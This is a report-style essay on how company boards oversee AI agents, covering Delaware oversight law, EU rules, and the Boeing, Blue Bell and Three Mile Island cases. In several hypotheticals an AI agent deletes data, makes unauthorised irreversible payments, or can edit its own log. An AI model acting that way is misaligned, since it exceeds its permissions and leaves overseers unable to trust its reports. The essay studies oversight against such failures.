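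Gesser and colleagues add that boards can rely on management and outside advisers, as Delaware law allows, and can ask them for training and regular reports. This works well when the advice is sound, but directors' legal protection doesn't correct a mistaken report or restore data that an AI agent has deleted. Experts in the interviews warned that directors without technical knowledge may not know which review to commission or whether a consultant has done it well. Law firms are among the recommended advisers, so they have some interest in boards relying on outside advice.

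The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Gesser and colleagues would still appoint an expert who has the other qualities of a good director, and they want every director to have basic AI literacy. The banking studies also give little reason to expect that an expert will reduce risk just by joining the board. A company whose agents only draft internal documents could reasonably do without an expert director. The case for appointing one is stronger at a company whose agents move large sums or control machinery, because its directors may be unable to undo the harm if a report misleads them.

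A board without an expert director can hire an adviser who reports to a board committee and meets with it without management present. Directors can test the adviser before relying on the advice. Internal auditors could plant ten faults in a copy of an AI agent's system, such as a permission to delete backups or a spending limit that doesn't work, and the committee could count how many the adviser finds.

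## What the law requires of directors

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for the company's main risks and to respond to the warnings it produces. It does not require a board to have an AI expert or hire an adviser. Directors can meet this duty of oversight with fairly modest effort, and none has lost a trial over it in the 30 years since a court first described it. European rules for banks and essential services require more, and they name the board directly.

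### The duty of oversight

The duty is also called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 decision about Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million following an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented the payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that their company has a reasonable information and reporting system. He also wrote that this kind of claim was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

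In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty of oversight if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it, for instance by disregarding a red flag (a warning that reaches the board and calls for a response). Either way, they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. The bank in that case, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The suit against its directors was dismissed because they had a compliance programme and received reports on it, even though the programme had not prevented the reporting failures.

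Oversight claims rarely get past a motion to dismiss, according to Sidley's *Board's Good-Faith Oversight of "Mission Critical" Risks Insulates Directors from "Caremark" Claim*. They are usually derivative suits, which a shareholder brings in the company's name, with any damages going to the company. Since the claim belongs to the company, the shareholder normally has to first ask the board to sue. A court excuses this step only if specific facts show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability.

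Shareholders have to find those facts before they sue, mostly by requesting minutes and board papers. Delaware's legislature restricted that access in 2025, partly in response to the growing number of oversight claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

### Why charters protect careless directors but not disloyal ones

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting honestly in the company's interest. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company include a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. The legislature added this option in 1986, a year after the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company too hastily. The clause cannot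 cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law.

*Stone v. Ritter* placed the duty of oversight under the duty of loyalty. A charter clause therefore cannot excuse a breach of it, but shareholders have to prove something close to deliberate neglect. If a board spends ten minutes on a proposal to let an AI agent pay suppliers, asks nothing about limits, and the company loses $20 million, the directors were careless, perhaps grossly so, but with the clause they would owe no damages. The clause would not protect them if emails showed that they knew the agent was breaking the law and chose not to look into it.

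Executives have less protection than directors. In a 2023 decision about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. Charter clauses can protect senior officers from some claims of carelessness, but not from claims brought in derivative suits. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, argued in The D&O Diary in 2026 that a general counsel can't meet the duty of oversight by approving a contract with an AI supplier and then ignoring what the supplier does.

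### Blue Bell and mission-critical risk

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, so contamination threatened its whole business. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company recalled all of them. According to the shareholder who sued, the board had no committee for food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had received contamination warnings in earlier years, but nothing in the board's minutes showed that the directors had heard about them.

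In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must "try" to put in place a reasonable board-level system for monitoring mission-critical risks. Food safety was so central to Blue Bell's business that the directors had to monitor it themselves and could not leave managers to decide what to report. Blue Bell argued that it followed food-safety regulations, that inspectors visited its plants and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations, but the court held that this was not enough.

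The court assumed the complaint's allegations were true and let the case proceed. Meson points out that the shareholder did not have to show that the directors had ignored a specific warning, because the alleged absence of any system was enough. But a board can avoid Blue Bell's position fairly easily by having a committee whose charter covers the subject and which receives a report every quarter.

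### Business risk and breaches of law

Under Delaware law, directors must not knowingly let the company break the law, but they may take lawful business risks, even unwise ones that lose money. Courts are reluctant to second-guess such decisions, a principle known as the business judgment rule. In 2009 the Court of Chancery applied the rule to Citigroup's directors, whom shareholders had sued over losses on risky mortgages.

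The court took a similar approach to cybersecurity in its 2022 decision on SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update that up to 18,000 customers downloaded. Shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, although two of its committees were responsible for it. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity is mission-critical for companies that provide online services. He still dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not identified a law that the directors knowingly let SolarWinds break. He also found that poor reporting between a committee and the board is not bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

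A more recent decision, *Marchner v. Riley* (Will, 2026), shows how much a shareholder has to prove. The investment bank B. Riley Financial put $216.5 million into the 2023 buyout of a company run by Brian Kahn, a friend of the bank's founder. Prosecutors then uncovered a fraud at another firm connected to Kahn, the buyout failed, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million. A shareholder alleged that the directors had ignored falling profit forecasts, debt downgrades and badly secured loans.

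Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the suit. B. Riley had an active audit committee, external auditors and outside lawyers, so its directors had not completely failed to set up an oversight system. Its auditor had found weaknesses in the controls over investment valuations, but Will held that having a flawed system is different from having none. The supposed red flags were ordinary business risks, not signs of illegality. The complaint also alleged that directors "should have" known certain facts, but the law requires proof that they did know. When evidence of the fraud emerged, the board hired two law firms, one after the other, to investigate.

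Under the opinion, directors have no duty to monitor legal compliance inside a separate company. A board that buys an AI agent probably doesn't have to check whether the developer follows its own safety rules, but it must still oversee its own company's use of the agent. Meson argues that buying a system does not transfer the buyer's legal obligations to the seller.

Directors may escape liability even for an apparent breach of law. On 30 October 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of Illumina, a biotechnology company that had completed an acquisition despite a European Commission order to wait. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) reports that shareholders blamed the directors for a fine of about €432 million and $3.09 billion in other costs. But Europe's highest court had since ruled that the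 Commission lacked jurisdiction, so the order had no legal basis. The directors had also taken extensive legal advice and believed they could go ahead. Where AI law is similarly unsettled, directors who take careful advice but misjudge the law will probably not be liable.

### Settlements and the first full trial

Delaware courts sometimes refuse to dismiss oversight claims. Sidley counted five such cases in the three years from 2019. More have followed, including one over the drug company Teligent, which Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes. Once a claim survives, directors face years of litigation and have a strong reason to settle. Bloomberg Law reported that directors of Cencora, a drug distributor accused of ignoring suspicious opioid shipments, settled for $111 million.

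Shareholders of Meta, which owns Facebook, sought far more. They claimed that its leaders had let the company break a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, which fined it $5 billion in 2019. The trial opened on 16 July 2025 with $8 billion at stake, according to a summary of an article by Yehonatan Shiman on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page. The defendants settled on the second day for $190 million, about 2% of the claim, and the judge never ruled on whether they had acted in bad faith.

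Blue Bell therefore became the first case to go through a complete trial, which ran from 24 February 2026 until late March. Paul Kruse, the company's former chief executive, who had earlier pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the outbreak, testified that its leaders regularly reviewed sanitation reports and that the board met monthly (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). But the vice president of operations testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the chief executive had stopped further tests and sold the products (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026).

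Blue Bell had started testing for dangerous bacteria after the US Army, a large customer, repeatedly complained about high levels of coliforms, which are usually harmless but can indicate poor sanitation. The defendants said they had seen no connection between coliforms and listeria. At an August hearing, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook said their claim was very hard to reconcile with the decision to test, according to KWHI's *Judge Challenges Blue Bell's Defense in Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026). The shareholder's estate puts the company's loss at $346 million. Cook does not appear to have ruled by early December.

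A judgment against the directors would show what evidence proves bad faith. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about how they monitored warnings had surprised the court.

### What directors may take on trust

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on other people's reports. It covers reliance on an outside expert only if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence.

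A shareholder can overcome this protection by showing, for example, that the directors did not actually rely on the report or that they knew the expert was unqualified. Matera adds in *Algorithmic Oversight* that directors have to reassess their reliance from time to time. It would make sense to do this whenever the company changes an agent's model.

No Delaware court appears to have decided whether directors may rely on an AI system's output in the same way. The section refers to officers, employees, committees and "any other person", and an AI system is none of these. If the finance chief uses AI to draft a report on the invoice agent, checks it and presents it as her own, the board can rely on it as an officer's report. If directors ask a chatbot whether the agent is safe and act on the answer, they are not relying on anyone the section covers.

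Automatic logs are a harder case because they may count as the company's records. A director could argue that a dashboard showing no failed payments was such a record. Good faith would still matter, and the director would have difficulty claiming it if auditors had already warned the board that the agent could edit its own log.

### A board whose agent makes irreversible payments

Suppose a listed Delaware company lets an AI agent pay suppliers and cannot recall a payment once it settles. The company loses $30 million, and a shareholder sues the directors. The size of the loss would matter much less than whether the agent broke a law and what the directors knew. American sanctions law, for instance, forbids paying certain people and companies, and a company can break it by mistake.

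| Before the loss | Likely result for directors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The board set spending limits and read quarterly reports, but the limits failed | Claim fails | A reporting system existed, and its failure does not prove bad faith |
| Directors knew the agent often paid invoices twice, but kept it running to save staff costs | Claim fails | They took a business risk and broke no law |
| Managers knew that the agent was paying a supplier under sanctions, but did not tell the board | Claim probably fails | The directors did not know, although the managers may be liable |
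| At a company whose whole business is processing payments, the board had no committee, report or discussion covering the agent, which broke sanctions law | Claim may survive | The facts resemble those alleged at Blue Bell |
| Internal auditors told the board twice that the agent was paying suppliers under sanctions, and the directors did nothing | Claim probably survives | The directors consciously ignored a breach of law |

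Directors who knowingly tolerate double payments are much less likely to be held liable than directors who ignore a small sanctions breach, even though the double payments could cost the company more money.

Accounting law requires listed American companies to have internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. If an AI agent repeatedly makes payments that nobody authorised, the company may be breaking that rule. An auditors' report of such payments would be a red flag for a possible legal violation as well as a financial loss. A shareholder suing the directors would still have to show that they read the report and consciously did nothing.

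A warning also has to resemble the harm that follows. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often represents companies, reports that the Court of Chancery applied this requirement in August when it dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors. If the agent sent payments to a criminal, an earlier report that staff had found its interface confusing would be a weak red flag, while a report that it had accepted false bank details during testing would be a much stronger one.

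The doctrine is poorly suited to irreversible actions because courts rarely judge how fast a board responds. Will quotes an earlier decision under which complaints about "the timing or success of corrective action" necessarily fail. Suppose directors learn that the agent is paying false invoices and ask for a report in 30 days, but don't stop the agent. If it can pay out $50,000 a day, the company could lose another $1.5 million before they read the report. A court would probably still treat the request as a good-faith response.

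The duty of oversight gives outsiders no claim against directors. A derivative suit compensates the company for its own loss, so a supplier or stranger harmed by the AI agent would have to sue the company under some other law. Hugging Face, for example, could not have used the duty to recover its losses from OpenAI's directors.

### Whether AI is a mission-critical risk

Several lawyers argue that boards should already treat some AI systems as mission-critical. Matera, a law professor who also runs a law firm, argues that AI does not change the legal standard but does change the evidence of good faith. He is mainly concerned with AI that companies use to detect fraud or filter complaints, because it determines which warnings people see. A board using such a system should make a manager responsible for it, receive regular reports, review its performance and have a way to escalate problems.

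Matera also suggests a new kind of red flag, evidence that the monitoring system itself is failing. Suppose a program flags about 40 suspicious invoices a week for a year while the number of invoices doubles. Each alert would look normal, but directors should ask why the number of alerts hasn't risen. Directors who saw those figures and consciously ignored them would be in a weaker position than directors whose program gave no sign of trouble.

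Meson goes further and says that the duty of oversight applies to the adoption of AI, even before the system is in use. He thinks the board-level duty almost certainly applies where AI performs core functions in areas such as lending, hiring, insurance or the detection of money laundering. This is a sensible reading of *Marchand* for companies whose business depends on those decisions, but it doesn't mean that every purchase of AI software exposes directors to a serious claim.

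*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a post from Harvard's ethics centre, concedes that Delaware courts have given no clear test for what is mission-critical. It suggests that AI could be the "extreme hypothetical" that the SolarWinds judge mentioned, in which directors fail so badly to oversee a business risk that they are liable even though the company broke no law. That is possible, but the judge used the phrase while dismissing a claim about an attack that reached thousands of customers.

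The opposite view is that the bad-faith test leaves most poor oversight unpunished, and that AI widens the gap because companies have few AI-specific laws to break. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, though states have passed narrower ones, including some for frontier developers. The AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Meson treats as the working standard for AI governance, is voluntary, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law, though it may look bad in court.

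Older laws apply to some AI systems. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with a student-loan company whose AI lending models had disadvantaged applicants by race and immigration status, according to Meson. A hiring or lending system can easily break discrimination law, but an agent that deletes its own company's database or pays the wrong supplier may do enormous damage without breaking any law.

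Both views can be right, because the duty of oversight sets the standard for how directors should behave, while the bad-faith test determines when they are personally liable for falling short of it. Defenders of the test argue that directors would refuse sensible risks, or refuse to serve, if every failed project could cost them their savings. This argument is reasonable for losses to shareholders, who chose to invest, but weaker when much of the loss falls on people outside the company.

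Competition between states also discourages Delaware from getting tougher on directors. Texas law presumes that directors act in good faith, and some large companies have left Delaware. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Bloomberg Law that the Blue Bell court might describe what directors must do but set the standard so high that it has "no real bite".

Advisers, including the law firm MoFo in *Director Oversight of AI Requires Strong Processes and Good-Faith Engagement*, consistently recommend a register of AI uses and independent tests. MoFo's guide also recommends minutes showing that directors asked questions and ordered action. Good minutes help directors in court, but a board could follow all the advice on documentation and still have an agent that makes payments without a working spending limit.

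### Rules that name the governing body

The European Union has two laws that assign technology risk to the board itself. One of them, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It makes a firm's "management body" ultimately responsible for the risks of its information technology. Under Article 5, that body must approve the firm's resilience strategy, set its tolerance for technology risk, review its recovery and audit plans, provide a budget, and have reporting channels for major incidents. DORA's definition of technology risk is broad enough to cover an AI agent that makes payments.

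The EU's NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Article 20 requires management bodies to approve and oversee their organisation's cybersecurity measures, and allows them to be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. The details of liability vary between countries because each member state has to write the directive into its own law. The deadline for doing so was October 2024, and many states missed it.

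Article 5 of DORA requires directors to keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date, including through regular training that matches the risks their firm faces. Article 20 of NIS2 requires them to take training so they can identify cyber risks and assess how the organisation manages them. Delaware law has no equivalent training requirement.

Regulators can enforce the European duties before anyone suffers a loss. A supervisor could ask to see the board's approved risk tolerance and object if none exists, without having to prove that directors knew they were neglecting their job. But a board can formally comply by approving a long policy it has barely read and attending a short course. Neither law requires directors to decide which actions an AI agent may take alone.

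American bank supervisors take a softer approach to model risk, using guidance that is not binding in the way a regulation is. Their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, made boards ultimately responsible for the framework that controls a bank's models, such as those that estimate loan losses. Directors were expected to keep model risk within the bank's tolerance, and banks were expected to have competent people who did not build a model challenge it. Federal banking agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the new version does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Banks still have to operate safely, but the model guidance does not explain how directors should oversee an agent that moves money.

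The EU's AI Act sets detailed rules for human oversight, but they apply to companies rather than individual directors. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, avoid over-relying on their output and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

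These high-risk duties are not yet in force. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, they may also indirectly affect Delaware directors. A Delaware company that uses such systems in Europe will have to comply with them, and a board that knowingly ignores a breach could face an oversight claim in Delaware.

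## Boeing's board before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's shareholders have sued its directors twice for failing in their duty of oversight, first after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX and again after a panel blew out of a plane in flight in 2024. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the first suit proceed in 2021 but dismissed the second in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). In the meantime, Boeing had set up nearly every mechanism that its board had lacked before the crashes. Neither suit reached trial, but the shareholders obtained board papers, so the court records show in unusual detail what the directors knew.

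### MCAS and the two crashes

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to counteract this. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

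On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. The same plane had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, but a different crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 did not know that the earlier crew had done this.

In November, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to use the same switch while Boeing worked on the software. The next month, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but the FAA let the planes keep flying.

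On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The pilots had switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, for 20 months. Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise a software error and correct it within seconds. Its redesigned MCAS relies much more on limits in the software itself, which compares both sensors and doesn't push the nose down repeatedly.

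### What Boeing's board lacked in 2018

In its 2021 opinion, the court treated airplane safety as mission-critical for Boeing. Taking the shareholders' allegations as true, it found that the board had made no good-faith effort to monitor safety.

No board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee covered risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. The full board did not regularly discuss safety, and its discussions of the MAX dealt mainly with production schedules and revenue. Managers were not required to report to the board on safety. They sometimes did, but mostly to pass on good news.

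Employees had raised safety concerns internally, but Boeing had no channel for passing such complaints to the directors. The company pointed out that the FAA had certified the plane and that managers reviewed safety. The court held, as in the Blue Bell case, that neither could replace monitoring by the board.

### How the board responded to the Lion Air crash

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about the crash a week after it happened. In mid-November, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from pilots and airlines. Muilenburg assured the directors that this was untrue. The board held its first call about the crash on 23 November, 25 days after it, and attendance was optional.

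In February 2019 the directors considered an internal investigation into the MAX and decided to wait until regulators had finished theirs. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened the following month.

The court concluded that the Lion Air crash was a red flag, and that the board had treated it mainly as a public relations and legal problem. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, David Calhoun, then the lead independent director, told reporters that the board had met very quickly after Lion Air and considered grounding the plane. The shareholders alleged that neither claim was true. The court took the false statements as a sign that the directors knew what they should have done.

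The planes kept flying while the board waited, so in Fisher's terms only grounding them would have kept the board's options open. Grounding them would have been very expensive, and the directors may not have known enough to order it, but they had not asked for the investigation that could have given them the information they needed.

### Boeing's reforms

In April 2019, the board formed a temporary committee to review safety, and in August it created the permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Later legal settlements added to these changes and made them harder to reverse.

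The directors settled the crash suit in November 2021, and their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. The terms required Boeing to have the safety committee, give it regular reports, and set up a safety organisation that answers to both the committee and the company's chief engineer. At least three directors had to have experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and the same person could no longer be both chief executive and chair.

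By then Boeing had also settled a criminal charge that it deceived the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021 it agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case if Boeing improved its compliance programme, including its controls over manufacturing records.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying a new plane. Under the act, the FAA must approve each of those employees individually, and manufacturers may not put undue pressure on them. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems, such as MCAS, that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilots. The act extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. It also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management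 systems, which are formal procedures for finding hazards and tracking whether the company has dealt with them.

Board papers quoted by Zurn show how different the board's oversight had become.

| | In 2018, as alleged in the crash suit | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for safety | None | Met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Safety on the board's agenda | No regular discussion | Discussed at every meeting |
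| Employees' safety complaints | No channel to the board | Regular reports on a confidential complaints system |
| News of a serious incident | A week after the Lion Air crash | Within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| First meeting about an accident | An optional call after 25 days | A committee meeting within a day |

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely.

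The four bolts that should have held the door plug in place were missing. Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier, had delivered the fuselage to Boeing with faulty rivets. In September 2023 Boeing's staff removed the bolts and opened the plug so that workers could replace the rivets. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and the staff closed the plug without putting the bolts back.

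Boeing's rules required staff to create a record whenever they removed a part, and that record triggered an inspection after they reinstalled it. Staff created no record when they removed the door plug, so nobody inspected it afterwards. An approval gate has the same weakness if it relies on an AI agent to report its own irreversible actions. A company can reduce that weakness by using separate software to detect those actions.

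### Official findings on production and safety culture

The FAA stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production, audited Boeing and Spirit, and alleged 97 breaches of its rules. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing for the bolts its factory staff forgot, because it had given them inadequate training, guidance and supervision in removing parts. The board also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with the same process.

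An expert panel set up under the 2020 act had already spent about a year studying Boeing's safety culture. The panel, which did not investigate the door plug, reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees had different views of that culture. Many employees did not understand their role in the new safety system, and some doubted that they could raise concerns without retaliation. The panel drew on surveys, company documents and more than 250 interviews. Its work is better evidence of conditions in Boeing's factories and offices than the reports managers gave the board.

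The Justice Department also concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement. This finding is harder to rely on because Boeing's guilty plea never took effect. The federal judge who rejected the plea deal in 2024 said the full extent of what Boeing had done to break the agreement was unclear.

### Why the court dismissed the door-plug suit

The shareholders argued that the directors had received dozens of red flags and ignored them. The plaintiffs could no longer claim that the board had no oversight system. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes their broader theory that companies should face stiffer liability when they fail again after reforming.

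Zurn applied the usual test of bad faith. Ninety-five pages of the complaint recited routine reports to the board and its committees, and she objected that relying on them would turn the volume of reporting from "a best practice into evidence of disloyalty." Her reasoning is sound but limited. Directors would have a reason to avoid frank reports about risks if any report they read could later count against them.

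She also held that a red flag must point to lawbreaking or a coming disaster and must closely resemble the harm that follows. Several of the warnings had some connection to the missing bolts, but they failed the test for other reasons.

| What management reported to the board or its committees | Connection with the door plug | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| An inexperienced workforce | Nobody on the job knew door plugs | Business risk |
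| Defects from Spirit, and repairs to fix them | Staff opened the plug to repair Spirit's rivets | Business risk |
| FAA letters and formal actions | The FAA had acted repeatedly since 2019 over records of removed parts | The complaint did not show that directors knew what the actions were about |
| Staff wrongly certifying that they had finished a step | Another failure of factory records | Management was already working on it |
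| Debris left in planes, poor control of tools, unapproved parts | None shown | Too different from the accident |

The FAA's letters were potentially the most useful warning. Directors learned from the compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 that Boeing had received letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The law did not require directors to ask what each one concerned, but a director who had asked might have learned about the process for keeping removal records, which later failed.

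Requiring a close resemblance between a report and the later accident may give directors who receive only summaries more protection than directors who receive details, because a general report is less likely to match. Courts have reason to require the resemblance, since almost any accident looks predictable to someone who searches three years of board papers afterwards. A board that wants to prevent accidents should still ask for the details.

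The shareholders also claimed that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn found that the targets had been flexible. For example, managers had planned to build 38 MAX planes a month by the end of 2022, but postponed this target to the middle of 2023. In April 2023, five months before staff left out the bolts, managers told the board that the planned rate was "proceeding with manageable risk".

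The dismissal bars the shareholders from filing the same claims again in the Court of Chancery. A separate federal suit about what Boeing told investors was still pending in August, according to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

Law firms welcomed the Delaware decision. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) calls it a practical roadmap for engaged boards, and recommends clear responsibility for mission-critical risks, effective escalation and a written record of directors' involvement. Boeing's board had most of these measures in place before the accident, so the case is evidence that they help protect against a lawsuit, but not that they are enough to protect passengers.

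### Whether the reforms were too recent

One explanation for the door-plug accident is that the reforms had not had time to work. The crash settlement was less than two years old when staff left out the bolts. Boeing had also laid off many workers during the pandemic and hired inexperienced replacements. Parts of the 2020 act were not yet in effect. The FAA issued its final rule on manufacturers' safety management systems in April 2024, three months after the accident, although Boeing had started a voluntary system.

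The Aerospace Safety Committee was four years old by September 2023. If the reforms were working slowly, some of the measures that the board received should have been improving by then. But the rate at which staff wrongly certified work stayed steady from 2021 to 2023, despite new training, simpler instructions and extensive analysis of the causes. Management admitted in its 2023 report that these efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. More time might have helped, but the board had little evidence that it would.

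### Whether they addressed design and neglected production

MCAS was a design failure and the missing bolts were a production failure, so Boeing and its regulators may have focused too much on preventing another design failure and too little on production. This is a fair criticism of the 2020 act, because it deals mainly with how the FAA certifies designs.

It is less convincing as a criticism of the board, because the directors knew that production was a problem and were spending time and money on it. The safety committee's remit covered manufacturing as well as design, and most of the reports listed in the door-plug suit concerned the factories. The 2021 criminal settlement required controls over manufacturing records, and a separate settlement with the FAA that year required closer checks on parts from suppliers. In October 2023 the board authorised a $100 million investment in Spirit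 to support its finances and operations.

The safety committee's members were independent directors with extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety, so a shortage of expertise doesn't explain the accident either. This fits the studies of banks, which found that adding a specialised committee made no measurable difference to risk.

### Whether they changed reporting more than conduct

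The best-supported explanation is that the reforms improved the board's information more than the way workers did their jobs. The board received regular reports on wrongly certified work for two years, but the rate of such work stayed the same. According to a June 2023 presentation, rework (repairs to earlier mistakes) had risen 2.4% since 2022. The expert panel found that the new safety system had not reached many employees.

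Some of these figures could have other explanations. Rework can rise because inspectors are catching a larger share of the defects. Boeing's complaints system received fewer reports in 2023 than in 2022, which could mean that employees had fewer concerns or that they were more afraid to raise them.

The reforms did change some conduct. Managers postponed production increases, and the committee met within a day of the door-plug accident and visited the factory within two weeks. Boeing also planted debris in planes to see whether its inspectors would find it. Planted requests can similarly test the people who approve an AI agent's actions.

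Boeing's history alone can't show how well the reforms worked, because nobody knows how many accidents the company would have had without them. The directors could have done everything reasonable and still been unlucky. But they had a reason to act before anyone knew which plane would fail, because a problem had stayed the same for three years.

A board can decide in advance what will happen if a measure does not improve. Boeing's board could have required managers to delay the next production increase unless wrongly certified work fell by a set amount within a year. The FAA imposed a similar condition after the accident, holding MAX production at 38 planes a month until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality controls. It did not allow an increase to 42 until October 2025. For the invoice agent, a board could order an automatic cut in the agent's daily spending limit if its rate of wrong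 payments has not fallen by an agreed date.

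## Nuclear power, offshore drilling and automated trading before and after major failures

Boeing's board took charge of safety only after two crashes, and other industries with dangerous technology have also often acted only after a disaster. Official inquiries into nuclear power, oil and automated trading found earlier warnings that people could have acted on. Later reforms gave new duties to chief executives and sometimes to directors, with mixed results. BP had its worst disaster three years after a panel advised its board on safety. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012, although regulators already had a rule meant to prevent such losses. Knight's failure is the closest parallel to AI agents, because its software made binding trades faster than people could stop it.

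### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Many nuclear reactors keep their cooling water under high pressure to stop it boiling. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve opens to release some of it and should then close. In September 1977 this valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose water. A gauge misleadingly showed the water level rising, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were adding more. They closed a backup valve about 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

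The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, examined what happened to the warning from Davis-Besse. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigated the incident. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that the mistake made there could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. Thirteen months later, the company had sent none. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, raised a similar concern in April 1978 and waited nine months for a reply. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, but the company had not told its customers.

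On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania while the reactor was running close to full power. The operators cut back the emergency pumps, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the relief valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Part of the reactor's core melted. The plant contained most of the radiation, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident expected a negligible effect on physical health. It estimated the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

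An AI agent's log can mislead people in the same way as that light. If the log lists a payment as cancelled, that may prove only that the agent sent the command. The bank's records would show whether the payment stopped.

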